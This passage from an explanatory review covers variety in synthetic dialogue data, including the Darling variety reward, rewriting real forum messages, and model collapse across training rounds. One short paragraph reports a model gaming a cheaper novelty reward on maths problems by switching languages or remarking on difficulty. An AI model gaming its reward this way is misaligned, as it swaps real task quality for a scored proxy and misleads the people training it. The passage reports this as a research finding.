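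A language model can give much less varied answers when asked for one at a time than when asked for a whole distribution. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced two different places, while a single request for a distribution produced 35. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in psychological experiments, also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the spread of human answers when asked to predict it than when researchers sampled the model's own answers ten times. These are different tasks, however, and a model may correctly predict that people will disagree but still give the same answer each time it responds as one person.

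For a dialogue dataset, the method would take the least compute if the program requested several plots for each seed and one conversation for each plot. Using the method at every turn takes more compute because the program discards most of the replies.

### Rewarding variety during training

Prompting works around the narrowing, while Li and colleagues tried to prevent it. Their method, Darling, has a model write eight answers to each training prompt, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. The reward is:

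reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from this one

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the other three jokes, a share of 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest, a share of 1. The reward is this share multiplied by the joke's quality, so a repeated pun with a quality of 0.9 gets 0.6, while an original joke with a quality of 0.7 gets 0.7. An original joke that isn't funny still gets a low reward.

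After training for both quality and variety on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users, the smaller Llama model gave an average of 5.49 different answers. It gave 5.28 before any of this training and 2.08 after training for quality alone. The model trained for both also beat the comparison answers in a standard test 55.2% of the time, compared with 48.7% after quality-only training. The researchers suggest that rewarding variety made the model explore more and so find better answers.

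Another reward, which took less compute, was based on four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. It preserved only 3.59 different answers. In a separate experiment with maths problems, the model learned to exploit this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Selecting conversations for rare words in a dialogue pipeline would encourage similar behaviour.

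Darling compares answers to the same prompt. In a dataset like SODA, where almost every prompt is different, it wouldn't detect that Madeleine's and Yamir's conversations share a plot. Comparing conversations across seeds would require a classifier that recognises the same plot when the people and problems differ.

### Rewriting real conversations

Variety can also come from real records. In *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites each record to remove private or offensive content and changes as little else as possible. PersonaFactory also rewrites existing chatbot messages, but its purpose is to add styles.

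The researchers took 100,000 pairs of messages from a political board on 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite them. For comparison, the same model wrote 100,000 short conversations from scratch. The researchers measured variety in 10,000 examples from each set. ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, so lower values mean more variety.

| Dataset | Average distance between embeddings | Average ROUGE-2 | Average toxicity |
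|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | – | 0.0037 | 0.19 |
| Rewritten messages | 1.1 | 0.0038 | 0.13 |
| Purely synthetic chat | 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.14 |

Pairs of purely synthetic conversations shared about three times as much wording as pairs of rewritten ones. The rewritten messages were almost exactly as varied as the originals. They were also slightly less toxic, on average, than the synthetic chat. On a map of the embeddings, the synthetic conversations formed several dense clusters away from the real messages.

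Rewriting also preserved some features of human writing. After a small Gemini model was trained on the rewritten messages, a larger one failed to identify its answers as machine-written 31% of the time, compared with 4% before training.

The test doesn't show how a carefully seeded dataset such as SODA would compare, and its pairs of messages are much shorter than most dialogues. A bigger obstacle for social conversation is that the method needs real records, and few are available. The method might make more records usable by removing personal information from them. In a test on sentences containing 108 kinds of personal information, the rewriting model removed 99% of it, while a commercial detection service found 53%. But details spread over several messages in a private chat can still identify someone, and the researchers leave that problem to future work.

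### Model collapse

Variety could shrink further if models keep training on one another's output. Model collapse is the loss of rare cases, and eventually of quality, that happens when each model trains on text written by the previous one.

Chance alone can start the process. Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations is a quarrel that ends without a reconciliation, and that a model has learned this frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 conversations, the probability that none of them is such a quarrel is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The next model then has no examples of one to learn from. If each new model learns only the frequencies in the latest 1,000 conversations, the chance that these quarrels have disappeared after ten rounds is about 84%. Real models can combine what they have learned into something new, so they may lose rare cases more slowly. Top-p sampling speeds up the loss because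 it excludes the least likely words in every round.

The decline is more likely to continue if the original data is discarded. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model over several rounds, each time on the previous version's output. The model got worse at predicting the original human text, and its output shifted towards sequences to which the first model had assigned a high probability. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller.

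Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in every round with adding new synthetic data to everything collected before. In their experiments, replacing the data made the models worse, while adding to it avoided the collapse. Their analysis of linear regression shows why. If the first model's error is e, the error after n rounds is:

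- **Replacing the data:** n × e
- **Adding to the data:** at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

After ten rounds, the first is 10e and the second is about 1.55e. The second never exceeds about 1.64e, however many rounds follow, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the growing dataset and its errors matter less.

Checking the samples is another defence, but Yi and colleagues predict that the model will drift towards whatever the checker scores highly. A filter can increase variety, as West and colleagues found with facts about everyday life, but only if the faulty items are also the repetitive ones. A critic that gives low scores to quarrels would remove more of them than random filtering would.

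Most dialogue pipelines differ from the replacement experiments because they have only one round. GPT-3.5 wrote SODA, COSMO was trained on it, and the process ended there. COSMO had already been trained on human text. WeakDAP is closest to the experiments that keep the real data, since it reuses the gold data in every round.

Synthetic-Persona-Chat is closer to a repeated loop, because its winning conversations became examples for the next round. Its use of critics also makes it resemble the experiments with verification, except that the same model wrote and checked the conversations.

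Datasets can also form a longer chain. GPT-3 wrote most of the facts behind SODA, GPT-3.5 turned them into stories and dialogues, and ChatGPT used those stories to write Conversation Chronicles. Each model also drew on its own knowledge of human text, but any kind of situation missing from GPT-3's facts had to enter the later datasets some other way.
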